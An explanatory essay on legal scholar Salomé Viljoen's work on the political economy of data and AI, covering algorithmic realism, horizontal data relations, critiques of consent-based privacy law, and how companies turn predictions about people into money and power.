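# Salomé Viljoen on data, AI and economic power

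## Viljoen's approach to data, AI and the law

Salomé Viljoen is an assistant professor at the University of Michigan Law School who studies the law and political economy of data and artificial intelligence (AI). She teaches contracts, privacy, commercial surveillance and data governance. Much of her writing concerns what companies and governments may legally do with data about people, who gains from it, and who ought to decide how it is used. She holds that companies collect such data mainly to learn about whole populations, and that this knowledge gives them economic and political power that individual rights cannot govern.

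Her main publications move from computer science towards law. In January 2020, while holding posts at Cornell and New York University, she published *Algorithmic Realism* with Ben Green, then at Harvard. It criticises how computer scientists reason about social problems. In 2021, while at Columbia Law School, she published *The Promise and Limits of Lawfulness*, on calls to regulate technology companies, and *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, a long *Yale Law Journal* article that sets out her central theory. She later wrote *Towards a Legal Understanding of Social Data* with Amanda Parsons of the University of Colorado. In 2025 she published a handbook chapter, *Social Data's Role in Law and Political Economy*, and an essay on the Trump administration's aims for US data infrastructure, which the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard lists as *The Right Understands That All Governance is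 Data Governance*.

### Law and an economy built on information

Viljoen belongs to law and political economy, a school of legal scholarship that studies how law creates and distributes economic power. Its members reject the habit of treating contract and property law as economic matters and only public law as political. Anh Nguyen of the University of Amsterdam gives the example of quantum technologies in a short explainer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). These technologies have no market yet, but patents, export controls and public procurement already shape who will have access to them. On this view, law helps determine from the start which technologies people build and who owns them.

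Viljoen writes that scholars in this school also largely share a commitment to social democratic or democratic socialist reform. A reader can accept the claim about how law works without accepting that political programme.

Viljoen is concerned with informational capitalism, an economy in which collecting and processing information is a central way of making wealth. She takes the term chiefly from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who defines it as a regime in which market actors use knowledge, culture and networked information technology to extract surplus value, including the surplus that consumers would otherwise keep. Cohen adds that data about people now serves as a fourth factor of production, alongside land, labour and money. The sociologist Manuel Castells had earlier described informational capitalism as capitalism combined with a mode of development based on information.

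Viljoen uses the term "social data" for digital data that records human activity or that someone can use to infer or predict it. In her 2025 chapter, she includes data about one person that a company collects from another, and even data that comes from no person, so long as it supports reliable inferences about what people do. A building's electricity readings would qualify if they showed when the tenants were at home. Social data is a wider category than the "personal data" or "personally identifiable information" that most US privacy statutes use to define their scope.

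### Beyond fairness in algorithms

Viljoen came to data law after studying why computer scientists' well-meant algorithms so often did harm in courts, hospitals and city governments. Green and Viljoen blamed a style of reasoning they call algorithmic formalism. To write an algorithm, a designer has to state the inputs, outputs and goal in mathematical form. Green and Viljoen accept this step, since forecasting the weather or running a water system requires some formalising, but they object to the habits that tend to come with it. Designers regard their work as neutral and assume that an algorithm suits every problem. They also judge their work only by quantities the mathematics can express, such as running time or accuracy, a habit Green and Viljoen call internalism.

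Traffic planning shows how internalism goes wrong. Planners have long used models in which more road capacity means less congestion. These models leave out how people respond when planners act on them. When the roads improve, people drive more, and the congestion returns.

By 2020 the usual remedy for a harmful algorithm was to define fairness mathematically and require the system to satisfy the definition. Green and Viljoen thought this repeated the original mistake, with fairness added as another variable. In predictive policing, for example, software forecasts crime from past data. Engineers can test the forecasts for accuracy and adjust the system to meet a chosen fairness standard. Neither step changes the definition of crime or what the police do with the forecasts. Green and Viljoen trace these systems to "broken windows" policing, a strategy of cracking down on minor disorder, which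 they describe as ineffective and racially discriminatory. A system could therefore pass every formal test and still help keep that strategy in place by giving it a technical justification.

This argument about what a fairness test can establish seems sound. Green and Viljoen do not measure how much damage any particular system has done, and rely on other people's research for that.

Their alternative draws on legal history. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with the freedom to make contracts. The judges reasoned from a general principle and paid little attention to actual working conditions. The legal realists, American jurists who attacked this style of judging, answered that a law should be judged by its effects. Robert Hale pointed out that employers coerced workers too, so a court that protected "freedom of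 contract" was taking a side on who could coerce whom. Law and political economy descends from this movement, and Hale's argument about workplaces extends easily to the digital markets Viljoen studies.

Under algorithmic realism, designers should likewise say openly which values a project serves, find out how its users are likely to behave, and be ready to conclude that no algorithm is needed. One of the two authors had worked for a city ambulance service that wanted faster response times. A formalist would have optimised the dispatching. The author instead found from the call records that many ambulances were going to people who were homeless, mentally ill or addicted to drugs, and who needed social services more than emergency medicine. The ambulance service set up a separate unit, travelling by bicycle or car, to connect these people with social services, and used the call data to decide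 where and when the unit would work.

The story illustrates the method well, but it is a single case, and Green and Viljoen don't report response times from before and after. They acknowledge that the method cannot determine which vision of the good a designer should pursue, and that it may do little about algorithms that serve discriminatory policies or exploitative business models. Green has since developed the project on his own in a book for data scientists, also called *Algorithmic Realism* (2026). Viljoen turned to the business models and the law behind them.

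### Why more law may not be enough

In the late 2010s, public opinion turned against the large technology companies, which journalists called the "techlash". Companies responded with ethics boards and statements of principle. Many critics saw these as public relations and called for regulation instead. Viljoen shares their suspicion of corporate ethics but argues that appeals to law can fail in much the same way.

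One of her two main examples is Uber. In 2017 the company faced a criminal investigation into Greyball, a program it had used to hide from local regulators, along with allegations of sexual harassment at its offices and a growing backlash from drivers over low pay. Its board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate the workplace culture, then adopted governance reforms and removed the chief executive. Uber came out looking law-abiding, and its terms for drivers, which were lawful, did not change. Her other example is Microsoft, which responded to demands for a ban on facial recognition by refusing to sell the technology to California police, endorsing federal legislation and publishing principles against unlawful use, while continuing to develop the product.

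Viljoen's *Ferment is Abroad* sets out a shorter version of the argument and breaks the manoeuvre into steps. A company or a critic singles out certain practices as unlawful. Dealing seriously with those practices separates them from the core business. The rest of the business is lawful, so it comes to seem legitimate and beyond the reach of democratic decision, regardless of its effects on other people.

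Viljoen thinks critics make this easier when they describe the digital economy as lawless. Her example is Shoshana Zuboff, who described inner life as an ungoverned continent that companies plunder, and who placed some hope in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the problem is a lack of law, a company can solve it by complying with the GDPR. Viljoen replies that contract law, trade secrecy and free-speech doctrine already protected what the companies did, and that the companies also help write new rules. In Virginia, Amazon raised its political donations tenfold over four years before legislators passed a privacy bill that Amazon had drafted. Some firms used the GDPR's consent rules to bring back technologies that Europe had banned.

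Two company histories and a handful of lobbying episodes show that the manoeuvre exists, but not how often it succeeds, and Viljoen concedes that GDPR enforcement had picked up by the time she published. She hasn't given up on law, but she prefers legislatures to courts because judges can narrow over decades what other judges have granted. More than sixty years after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, for example, over half of American schoolchildren were in racially concentrated districts. She favours measures including bans on facial recognition, local surveillance ordinances and tougher use of existing powers against unfair business practices.

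### US privacy law and "data as individual medium"

Viljoen calls the US rules on data collection, as they stood in 2021, a patchwork. Terms of service, which are contracts, govern most data about people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states police those contracts under general consumer-protection law, the FTC mainly by holding companies to their own promises. Separate federal statutes cover health records, credit reports, children's data and educational records. A few states have gone further. Illinois has a law on biometric data, and California lets residents ask what a company has collected about them and opt out of the sale of that data.

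Many of these statutes draw on the Fair Information Practice Principles, guidelines that date back to a 1973 federal report and equate fair processing with individual control. The result is "notice and choice", or "notice and consent", in which a company tells users what it collects, the users agree, and the terms are then presumptively valid. Some laws add rights, such as the right to correct a credit report, but nearly always leave it to the individual to use them. Viljoen notes exceptions, such as the credit-reporting statute's limits on who may use a report and for what purposes.

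Scholars had been criticizing this regime for years before Viljoen did. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and nobody can bargain over them. A 2008 study she cites estimated that the average user would need 76 days to read a year's worth of them. Companies can design their screens to steer people into agreeing. And because a company can reuse the same data indefinitely, a single decision made when the data is collected gives little indication of where it will end up.

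Unlike these criticisms, which suggest that better consent would help, Viljoen's own objection would hold even if every user read every policy and agreed freely. The agreement would cover only the data subject, the person from whom the company collects the data, but the company could apply what it learned to anyone who resembled that person. Viljoen calls this a horizontal data relation. She uses "data as individual medium" to describe law that treats data only as a matter of each data subject's own interests. Such law recognises harm to the data subject, from collection without consent to identity theft or a job lost through a false record, but not social informational harm, which falls on third parties when someone else's data is collected or used.

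Viljoen builds on the work of Priscilla Regan and Helen Nissenbaum, who were among the scholars to treat privacy as a social matter. Regan argued that no one can keep much privacy unless everyone has a minimum of it, and Nissenbaum tied privacy to the shared norms of each setting in which information moves. Viljoen disagrees with this tradition about why the social effects matter. In her reading, its members still base their concern on individual autonomy, because they think lost privacy is bad for society when it leaves people unable to form and act on a will of their own. She wants inequality to count as an informational harm in its own right, on an equal footing with lost autonomy.

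Stronger individual rights may in some cases protect third parties as well, by reducing the amount of data available. But Viljoen argues that such rights still leave each person to decide alone which uses of data are legitimate, even though many others have a stake in the result, and that they can block uses that would do good. Her proposal, data as democratic medium, would give such decisions to collective institutions.

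The individual model also fits poorly with what companies do. Viljoen sees a "large and growing gap" between data's formal status as a subject of consumer rights and its practical status as "quasi capital". When HBO Max launched in May 2020, it stayed off Roku and Amazon Fire TV for months, although the two accounted for 63% of streaming viewing time in the United States. Its owner, WarnerMedia, wanted more control over user data and advertising than either platform would give, and all the parties gave up considerable revenue rather than yield. Google took in about $135 billion of its $161 billion in revenue from advertising in 2019. Neither example isolates the value of data, since the HBO Max dispute was also about advertising money, and Viljoen warns that good estimates are scarce and that advertisers often exaggerate what they know about people. The HBO Max dispute does show companies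 bargaining over data as a business asset, which is hard to reconcile with a law that treats data only as a consumer's personal information.

### Three ways of seeing data

In her 2025 chapter, Viljoen sorts legal scholarship on social data into three approaches. Scholars can study data as a commodity, asking how law helps turn information into something with a price. They can also study it as a social relation that law and technology construct between people, rather than as a natural resource to be extracted or a part of the self, the two usual views. Finally, they can study it as a means of governing. Law regulates data, and those who hold it can use it to exercise power over others.

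She calls these different aspects of the same social processes and does not defend the borders between them. Her 2021 article gives the example of the US military, which bought location data from many sources, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The data was a commodity because it was for sale. It also grouped people by religion, regardless of what each of them had meant to disclose. Once the military had it, it was also a tool of state power. A privacy lawyer who asked only whether each user had clicked "agree" would miss most of this.

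Viljoen also does not treat all data collection as a wrong, because she sees data as a means of governing. In an earlier essay for the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, she argued against a blunt choice between allowing and preventing datafication, the transformation of information about people into a commodity. In her view, people also need a way to make positive claims about how a society should govern with data.

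## How data about one person is used on another

Viljoen's case against individual consent rests on horizontal data relations, in which a company applies what it learns from some people to others like them, who may never have dealt with the company. Her 2021 article illustrates this with an invented company, TattooView AI, and two invented men, Adam and Ben.

The setting is close to real events. In July 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology were testing tattoo-recognition software. The FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to a database with images of thousands of tattoos from prisoners and arrestees. It wanted software that could identify people by their tattoos and pick out tattoos associated with gangs. Viljoen imagines TattooView AI turning this research into a product that helps police decide whom to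 watch. She notes that police in several places already counted tattoos as evidence of gang membership, and that the data-analysis company Palantir was reportedly selling police a very similar tool.

### From Adam's tattoo to Ben's arrest

The company first collects tattoo images from a population that Viljoen labels P_collect, which includes Adam. It groups the images by a shared feature, in this case one tattoo design, and labels that design a sign of gang membership. It then trains a model to recognise the design and output that label. Finally, police run the model on a second population, P_use. Ben belongs to P_use because he has the same tattoo as Adam, and an officer detains him based on what the company learned from Adam and people like Adam.

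Adam and TattooView AI have a vertical data relation, which is one between a data subject and the organisation that collects the data. Data flows from him to the company on terms set by a contract and by general privacy and consumer law. Adam and Ben have a horizontal data relation, because the company uses data about one to classify the other. A horizontal relation always involves more than two people. Adam's upload connects him with everyone who has his tattoo, and Ben is connected with everyone who has supplied data about it.

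Companies, insurers and governments used to want data about Adam mainly to learn about Adam, and to some extent they still do. With machine learning, they can also use data about people who resemble Adam to infer things he does not know about himself. Or they can train a model on data about Adam's group and use it on strangers, which Viljoen considers the greater legal concern.

In the first of Viljoen's two versions of the story, the authorities photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody. He has no say and may object to the purpose. Critics of biometric surveillance usually focus on this kind of coercion, and their remedy, a right to refuse, works reasonably well here. Adam would probably use that right, and his image could not then be used against Ben.

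In the second version, TattooView AI builds its model from TattooID, a social site for tattoo enthusiasts that it has bought. Adam, who regrets having belonged to a gang, willingly uploads a picture of his tattoo and tags it as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. Ben still ends up under police observation, and improving Adam's consent would not help him, because Adam already agrees to everything the company does with the picture. Ari Waldman, who reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also concluded that the arrested man has an interest in how others use data about his tattoo, regardless of who uploaded the picture.

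An example with invented numbers shows how little any one decision matters. Suppose TattooID holds 1,000 uploads of the tattoo, and users have tagged 600 of them as gang-related. A simple model might score everyone who has the tattoo by the share of uploads that are tagged, which gives Ben 600/1,000, or 0.6. If Adam withdraws his tagged upload, Ben's score falls to 599/999, or about 0.5996. Police who watch everyone with a score above 0.5 would still watch Ben. It would take 200 withdrawals of tagged uploads to bring his score down to 0.5. If a user withdrew an upload without the gang tag instead, Ben's score would rise slightly, to 600/999, or about 0.6006. Paying Adam for his picture would leave Ben's score at 0.6.

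Real image-recognition models are far more complicated, but Viljoen argues that with them too, one person's data is nearly worthless until it is combined with everyone else's. The arithmetic also qualifies her first version of the story. Adam's refusal in custody keeps his own picture out of the database, and Ben is safe if nearly everyone else refuses too, but otherwise police need only find another prisoner with the same tattoo.

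Separately, the 0.600 does not mean that Ben has a 60% chance of belonging to a gang, because people who post on a tattoo site are not a random sample of people with tattoos. A better sample could fix that error, but Ben would still have no say in whether the police score him at all.

### Cambridge Analytica, Venntel and Ring

Data about one person can reveal information about another even without a trained model. Viljoen gives the example of a genetic test in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, a short restatement of her theory. A customer who sends a sample to 23andMe also reveals information about biological relatives, who share some of the same genes but have not consented. She writes that people normally cannot consent on someone else's behalf, yet in practice they do so constantly in the digital economy.

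The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica relied on both shared information and prediction. The firm acquired data from about 270,000 people who had downloaded an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". Through their Facebook networks, it obtained the profiles of about 87 million users, more than 300 for each person who had downloaded the app. Of these users, 70.6 million were in the United States. The firm then used the profiles to train a program that targeted political advertisements at some of Facebook's 190 million American users, according to how likely they were to respond. Even fully informed consent from the 270,000 could not have covered their friends, or strangers who resembled those friends. These figures do not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes.

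Viljoen's second case concerns US immigration authorities, which bought phone-location data from the company Venntel. The data came from games, weather apps and similar software on millions of phones. The agencies looked for phone activity in remote border areas and used it to find and arrest people they suspected of being undocumented immigrants. In her theory, a pattern of movement served the same purpose here as the tattoo in Ben's case. The case fits the theory imperfectly, because some of the people arrested were presumably carrying phones that supplied the data, so stronger consent rules might have protected them directly.

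Viljoen uses Ring, Amazon's video doorbell, to show how the problem arises between neighbours. Ring's Neighbors app lets users share crime and safety alerts, and by 2021 it had video-sharing partnerships with more than 1,300 local police agencies. Viljoen imagines a homeowner, Alice, who chooses to install the doorbell and approves of the partnership with the police. Alice has two neighbours, Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black. Neither agreed to the camera. Both may benefit from having their porches watched, and both face some risk, but Cara faces a greater risk that an alert will lead police or other neighbours to use violence against her.

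The scenario is plausible, but Viljoen does not estimate how often such violence happens. It also differs from the tattoo example because Alice's camera can record Cara herself, while TattooView AI draws conclusions about Ben from pictures of other people. Viljoen treats both as horizontal data relations, but they may call for different rules, since a limit on what doorbells may film would help Cara but not Ben.

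### Why equal collection can produce unequal harm

If every app in Venntel's supply chain collected location data on identical terms, a citizen and an undocumented immigrant who crossed the same stretch of desert would leave the same trace, but only the immigrant would risk detention for it. Viljoen adds that people whom immigration officials already scrutinise because of their race, ethnicity, religion or language also face more danger. A movement pattern becomes dangerous because an agency treats it as a sign of membership in a vulnerable group and acts on that, not because the pattern is oppressive in itself.

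Viljoen therefore thinks it is a mistake to judge data only by how a company collected it. In her account, datafication is wrong when it creates or worsens unjust relations between people, whether vertical or horizontal. Social informational harm is therefore partly a question of equality. Alice's bargain with Amazon harms both Beatrice and Cara, but the harm to Cara also helps to reproduce a racial hierarchy, which Viljoen regards as a different kind of wrong.

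The argument depends on first judging which relations are unjust. Someone who thinks the immigration laws are fair may describe the Venntel arrests as ordinary enforcement and see no injustice in the unequal risk. Viljoen's account of how data moves between people does not settle that disagreement.

### Paying people for their data

Some reformers want to give people property rights in their data, or to treat supplying it as paid work. Viljoen calls these proposals "propertarian". Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, created Solid, a system meant to let users own and control their data. The economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner proposed a labour market for data. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, launched a campaign to make companies such as Facebook and Google pay users a "data dividend".

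Viljoen agrees with these reformers that companies grow rich on a resource they don't pay for. But she doubts that people selling their data would have much bargaining power. A few large companies know what data is worth and would design the exchanges, while the sellers are scattered and each person's data is worth almost nothing on its own. She also thinks payment might erode privacy by giving people a reason to share more, with the strongest pressure on those who most need the money. Finally, sellers cannot foresee how their data will be used. People who tagged photos of their friends in 2009 could not have known that ten years later companies would use the pictures in facial-recognition products for police.

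Viljoen is less sure about the common objection that billions of tiny payments would be unworkable. Advertising exchanges already price and settle transactions on that scale, so the technical obstacle may be smaller than it seems.

The objection specific to her theory is that payment goes to the wrong person. Adam is paid for data that draws police attention to Ben. A lawful market could even strengthen the buyer's position. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), immigration authorities might have needed a warrant to demand location data from phone carriers or app companies. Viljoen argues that they weakened a constitutional challenge by buying the data from a broker, as anyone else could have.

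A data dividend could still be a reasonable way to share wealth, much like a tax on large companies, if nobody expected it to also protect Ben.

### Dignity-based rights and the GDPR

Other reformers see data as an extension of the person rather than something to sell, and they want rights over it that nobody can sign away. Viljoen calls this approach "dignitarian". Its most vivid version is Shoshana Zuboff's account of companies plundering people's inner lives. The EU's GDPR puts much of the approach into law. It gives people rights to see, correct, erase and move data about themselves and to object to its use, along with certain protections against automated decisions.

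Such rights would do more for Adam than a payment would. He could refuse collection, or argue that police may not use his own picture to detain him. But Viljoen points out that he could not stop the company from using tattoo images in general against Ben. Both men presumably want to avoid being detained because of a tattoo, and she calls it "arbitrary and nonsensical" to protect one and leave out the other. She also argues that choosing between the two programmes creates a dilemma, because payment accepts that companies will know a great deal about people, while dignity-based rights cannot share out the profits without allowing the sale they were meant to prevent.

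The GDPR is a hard test for this argument because it contains more than individual rights. Viljoen acknowledges in her footnotes that a company needs a lawful basis for any processing of personal data, and that consent is only one of six. Companies also have duties in how they store, transmit and process data, whatever an individual chooses. She notes that scholars disagree about whether those duties protect people beyond the individual case, and she does not settle the question.

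Some of the duties can protect Ben. Article 35 requires a company to assess data processing before starting it if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It does not limit the assessment to the people who supplied the data. Ben also gains rights of his own once a camera captures his tattoo, because the picture is personal data about him. The GDPR would cover TattooView AI's commercial work, while a separate EU directive governs data processing by the police. Viljoen's claim that dignity-based rights leave Ben unaccounted for is therefore too strong if it refers to European law as a whole.

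The claim holds up better in a narrower form. Ben may be able to contest what the police do with his picture, but he has no vote on whether the model should exist or what it should learn from other people's pictures. The company carries out the Article 35 assessment itself, and it has to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate". Viljoen also observes that the GDPR doesn't forbid the advertising business that gives companies much of their reason to collect data. It mainly makes that business more transparent.

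Some US law also works without individual consent. Viljoen presented her theory at a 2022 roundtable of the American Society of International Law, where the law professors Madhavi Sunder and Asaf Lubin and the privacy lawyer Kirk Nahra were discussants (Hamilton, *Remarks by Rebecca Hamilton*). In *Remarks by Kirk J. Nahra* (2023), Nahra defended America's separate privacy rules for separate industries, using the health-privacy rule under the federal statute HIPAA as his main example. The rule lets hospitals and insurers use patient information for the normal running of the health system without asking each patient. It sets special conditions for certain national priorities and requires the patient's specific authorisation for everything else. Nahra suggested that a broader privacy law could also define appropriate uses in advance, which would place real limits on companies and spare people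 many consent forms.

That proposal is relevant to Ben's problem because a legislature that can define permitted uses of data can also forbid one, such as scoring strangers for gang membership. Nahra does not develop the proposal this way. Nahra mentions the collective privacy issues in Viljoen's talk only near the end of the remarks, as something for lawmakers to consider alongside the sector-specific approach and the GDPR, and does not discuss whether harms to third parties are a side effect of data collection or part of its purpose.

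Even a person who has rights over a prediction may find them hard to use. Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue in *The Prediction Society* (2025) that privacy law handles algorithmic predictions badly because many of its protections concern accuracy. A person can correct a false record, but a forecast is neither true nor false until the event occurs. If police detain Ben because a model predicts that he will commit a crime, nobody can find out whether he would have. Predictions can also help cause the events they forecast, and models tend to repeat past bias because they learn from past data.

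Matsumi and Solove want the law to treat predictions separately from other inferences. The tattoo example shows why. Ben could in principle disprove the claim that he belongs to a gang, because it is about the present, but he has nothing to disprove when the claim is that he will commit a crime. Viljoen's definition of social data covers both kinds of inference, so her theory does not by itself explain why the prediction puts Ben in a worse position. The two accounts still fit together fairly well, since Viljoen explains why Adam's rights do not protect Ben, and *The Prediction Society* explains why giving Ben the same rights may not be enough.

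### Is this just a kind of pollution?

Economists call the harm that a transaction does to outsiders a negative externality. A factory and its customers agree on a price, for example, and the people downwind breathe the smoke. Several privacy scholars have described data in these terms, including Omri Ben-Shahar in his 2019 article *Data Pollution*. If the comparison holds, Viljoen's horizontal relations may add little to it. Governments already know how to tax pollution, cap it or make polluters pay damages, and they don't need the consent of the factory's customers to do so.

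Viljoen agrees that data collection produces externalities in this descriptive sense, but she argues that the comparison with pollution gets the motive wrong. A factory owner who could make the smoke vanish by magic would probably do so, if only to protect the company's reputation. A data company would not give up the link between Adam and Ben, because that link is much of what it sells. This profit is also why companies press people like Adam for as much data as they can get. On this view, a regulator who treats the link as an accidental by-product will underestimate how hard companies will work to keep it.

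The reply is persuasive about motive but does not show that the usual remedies would fail. A company can profit from predicting what Ben will do without profiting from every harm that follows. If TattooView AI's model wrongly marks Ben as a gang member, the company gains nothing from the mistake and would prefer to avoid it. Fines or damages for such errors could work much as they do for smoke. They would work less well where the service itself is the harm. Immigration authorities bought Venntel's data to find people to arrest, and more accurate data would not remove the harm to those people. A government that objected to that harm would have to restrict how the data is used.

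Viljoen also objects that calling something an externality reveals little about who bears it or why. The label applies equally to the effects on Beatrice and on Cara. An economist could answer that a tax or a rule can give extra weight to harms that fall on disadvantaged groups, as environmental regulators could when smoke drifts mainly over poor districts. But someone would still have to choose the weights, and neither Alice's contract with Amazon nor a market price for her data would supply them.

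## How companies turn prediction into money and power

In her answer to the pollution comparison, Viljoen assumes that companies profit from the link between one person's data and another person. Parsons and Viljoen (2024) explain how companies do this in *Valuing Social Data*, a *Columbia Law Review* article that opens with an invented pregnancy app called Pineapple.

Anna, who is sixteen weeks pregnant, tells a free app called Pineapple about her symptoms, sleep, meals and moods, and chats with other users in its forum. Pineapple promises in its privacy policy never to sell any individual's data, but it sells insights about its users as a group to advertisers, employment agencies and credit agencies, which combine them with data from streaming services, fitness trackers and online shops. Becca has never used Pineapple, but she streams television, wears a fitness tracker and shops online,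 and her habits have recently changed in the same ways as Anna's. Pineapple's clients infer that she is probably pregnant too. A diaper company might send her a coupon, and an employer's hiring software might drop her from the list of candidates as a risky and expensive hire.

The retailer Target similarly trained a model on customers who had signed up for its baby registry, then applied the model to customers who hadn't.

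### Prediction value and exchange value

Parsons and Viljoen separate two kinds of value. Prediction value is how useful social data is for inferring, predicting and influencing what people do. Exchange value is what a good, service or company is worth in money on a market. This adapts an old distinction in economics between a thing's use and its price. A coat keeps its owner warm whatever it would sell for. Similarly, a hospital could use pregnancy data to plan maternity ward staffing without selling anything.

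Prediction value is hard to price because it changes with the setting. Data may become less useful as it ages, or more useful when a company combines it with other data or finds a better way to analyse it. Several organisations can use the same data at once. A company can also keep data for years because it could help make predictions, and decide later how to use it.

The price of a prediction is also a poor measure of its effects. An advertiser might pay a few cents to learn that Becca is probably pregnant, but she could lose a job because of the same inference.

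### Three scripts

Parsons and Viljoen describe three "scripts" that companies follow to make use of prediction value. A company can follow several at once.

One script is to turn data directly into money, as data brokers do by selling or licensing it. Nobody seems to know how large their business is. The published article values the industry at $247.4 billion in 2022, while a 2023 draft by Parsons and Viljoen also cited an estimate of $8.83 billion for brokers' global revenues in that year. The two figures may measure different things, but they are so far apart that it is hard to rely on either.

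Targeted advertising brings in more money than selling data. Meta does not need to give advertisers its data, because it can charge them for reaching the people it expects to buy. The exchange value of the prediction is the extra amount an advertiser pays for a targeted advertisement over an untargeted one. In 2025 advertising brought in about $196 billion of Meta's $201 billion in revenue, or 98%. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, it brought in about $295 billion of $403 billion, or 73%, down from about 83% in 2019. These totals overstate what prediction earns, because someone who searches for a plumber will see advertisements for plumbers even if Google knows nothing else about them.

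Companies can also make money from prediction indirectly, and often later, by cutting costs, improving products or entering new markets. Netflix used data on its subscribers' viewing habits to decide which programmes to make, beginning with *House of Cards* in 2013. The clothing company Shein tracks what shoppers search for and can have a garment that matches a rising search term on sale in under two weeks. Parsons and Viljoen note in their shorter piece that some lenders look at how often applicants let their phone batteries die to help predict whether they will repay.

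Some of these uses also benefit customers. The retailer Dollar General found that purchases peaked near closing time and extended its hours, and sales rose 9.5% within a year. Parsons and Viljoen do not compare this increase with sales at shops that kept their old hours, and an attentive manager might have noticed the same pattern in person.

Other uses shift money from workers to the company. The delivery company DoorDash pays drivers a bonus for completing a set number of deliveries in a set time. Studies that Parsons and Viljoen cite found that such techniques lead people to work longer hours or accept lower pay overall. With detailed data on each worker, a company can also experiment to find the lowest wage they will accept.

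In the remaining script, a company uses prediction to gain economic or political power. Uber's Greyball program is the clearest example. From 2014, Uber drew digital boundaries around government buildings and flagged users it suspected of being police or city officials, to make it harder for them to catch drivers working illegally. This gave the service time to become popular, which made enforcement politically difficult. In Portland, Oregon, Uber began sending out drivers in breach of the rules and reached an agreement to operate legally two weeks later.

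Parsons and Viljoen anticipate the objection that companies seek power only to make profits later. They answer that power motivates companies in its own right, and that their criticism of the law would hold even if it didn't. Greyball seems to support the objection, since Uber presumably wanted power over the cities in order to win customers there. Power is still useful as a separate category because it covers effects that don't appear in any company's accounts, such as a city losing the ability to enforce its own rules.

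### Free services, ecosystems and acquisitions

All three scripts work better with data about more people, which gives companies a reason to put growth ahead of profit. Facebook had about 800 million users when it filed to go public in 2012, and it expanded its advertising business only afterwards. Amazon launched Prime in 2005 at $79 a year, with free two-day delivery, and one analyst estimated that it lost $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the programme.

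A company can also build an ecosystem, a set of connected products that people find hard to leave. Google's includes a search engine, email, a web browser and a phone operating system, and Google learns about a different part of a user's life from each. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in a 2017 talk that large companies sometimes "launch products not for the revenue, but for the data" and make money from that data through a different product. Parsons and Viljoen point out that this also helps companies avoid regulation. If the rules for one product are strict, a company may be able to use the data in another product with looser rules.

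Finally, a company can get data by buying another company that holds it. By April 2021 Google had acquired 268 companies, Apple 123, Amazon 111 and Facebook 105, and most of these were outside the buyer's original line of business. Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, had about 30 million active users and a decade of health data when Google announced in 2019 that it would buy the company. Microsoft paid $26 billion in 2016 for LinkedIn, which was losing money but had 433 million members.

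These deals do not show how much the data was worth. Companies also buy rivals to remove them, and a social network needs many members to be useful, whatever it does with their data. Parsons and Viljoen accept both points, and say that researchers are still developing systematic evidence on how companies' use of data relates to unusually high profits.

### What tax law and privacy law leave out

Tax law generally applies to prediction value only once it has become money. Companies pay tax on their income, not on how many users they have or what they can predict about those users. The problem is worse across borders, because the international rules date from the 1920s. Broadly, the country where a company operates may tax its business profits, and the country where an investor lives may tax the investor's gain from selling shares. The designers of these rules assumed that a company growing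 in value would also be earning profits where it operated.

Parsons and Viljoen imagine a company with millions of users in Argentina. It makes no profit, but its users and their data push up its share price. An American investor who bought shares for $1 million sells them for $5 million. The United States can tax the $4 million gain. Argentina gets nothing, although it educated the users and built the infrastructure the company depends on.

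One response is to tax companies on the data itself. The New York State Senate has proposed a tax based on how many residents a company collects data from, which would avoid pricing each person's data. Adam Thimmesch (2025), in *Data, Value, and Power in the Digital Age*, reviewed the article favourably and thought its tools would also help outside tax law. He had earlier called valuing personal data perhaps the biggest barrier to taxing these exchanges.

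The Argentine example shows a real gap, but the gap doesn't depend on data. A loss-making company with no data about people would produce the same result if its share price rose. The example also fits young companies better than established ones. Amazon, after years of small profits and losses, reported net income of $33 billion in 2021.

Privacy law governs how companies collect and handle data, mainly through individual consent, but does little about the commercial pressure to collect more. Borrowing from Julie Cohen, Parsons and Viljoen compare it to rules for growing and harvesting corn ethically. Such rules would not be enough to govern the financial markets that trade in corn, or the changes those markets cause on farms.

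Lawyers and campaigners also tend to worry about commercial data mainly when a government might obtain it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged a Los Angeles rule that required scooter companies to share location data with the city. The companies already held the same data and, unlike the city, could easily link it to named customers. Parsons and Viljoen accept that governments pose a danger, but they think this focus leaves the companies' own power largely unexamined.

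They also argue that the market produces too little of some kinds of data. Shoe preferences are easy to turn into money, so companies record them in detail. Local rainfall records could help people judge flood risk, but few companies can profit from them. A law designed only to reduce data collection would not fix this shortage.

### How a platform can design a market in its own favour

Prediction is more valuable to a company that also sets the rules of the market. In *Design Choices*, Goldenfein, Viljoen and McGuigan (2021) examine how platforms use mechanism design, a branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules that will produce it. For example, an economist might design an auction that leads people to reveal how much they really want something. *Design Choices* describes how online advertising markets and other platforms now rely heavily on these techniques.

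Suppose an advertising space goes to the highest bidder, who pays only the second-highest bid. An advertiser that thinks the space is worth $10 can safely bid $10, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the next-highest bid is $6, the advertiser pays $6 and comes out $4 ahead.

Now suppose the platform remembers that this advertiser usually bids $10 and secretly sets a minimum price of $9 for that advertiser alone. The same honest bid now costs $9. The advertiser bid honestly because the auction's rule made it safe to do so, and those bids gave the platform the information it needed to raise the price. The advertiser cannot see that anything has changed.

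In a 2021 court complaint that Parsons and Viljoen discuss, Texas alleged that Google encouraged advertisers to bid their true value and then used their past bids to set secret minimum prices for each of them. These allegations are not court findings.

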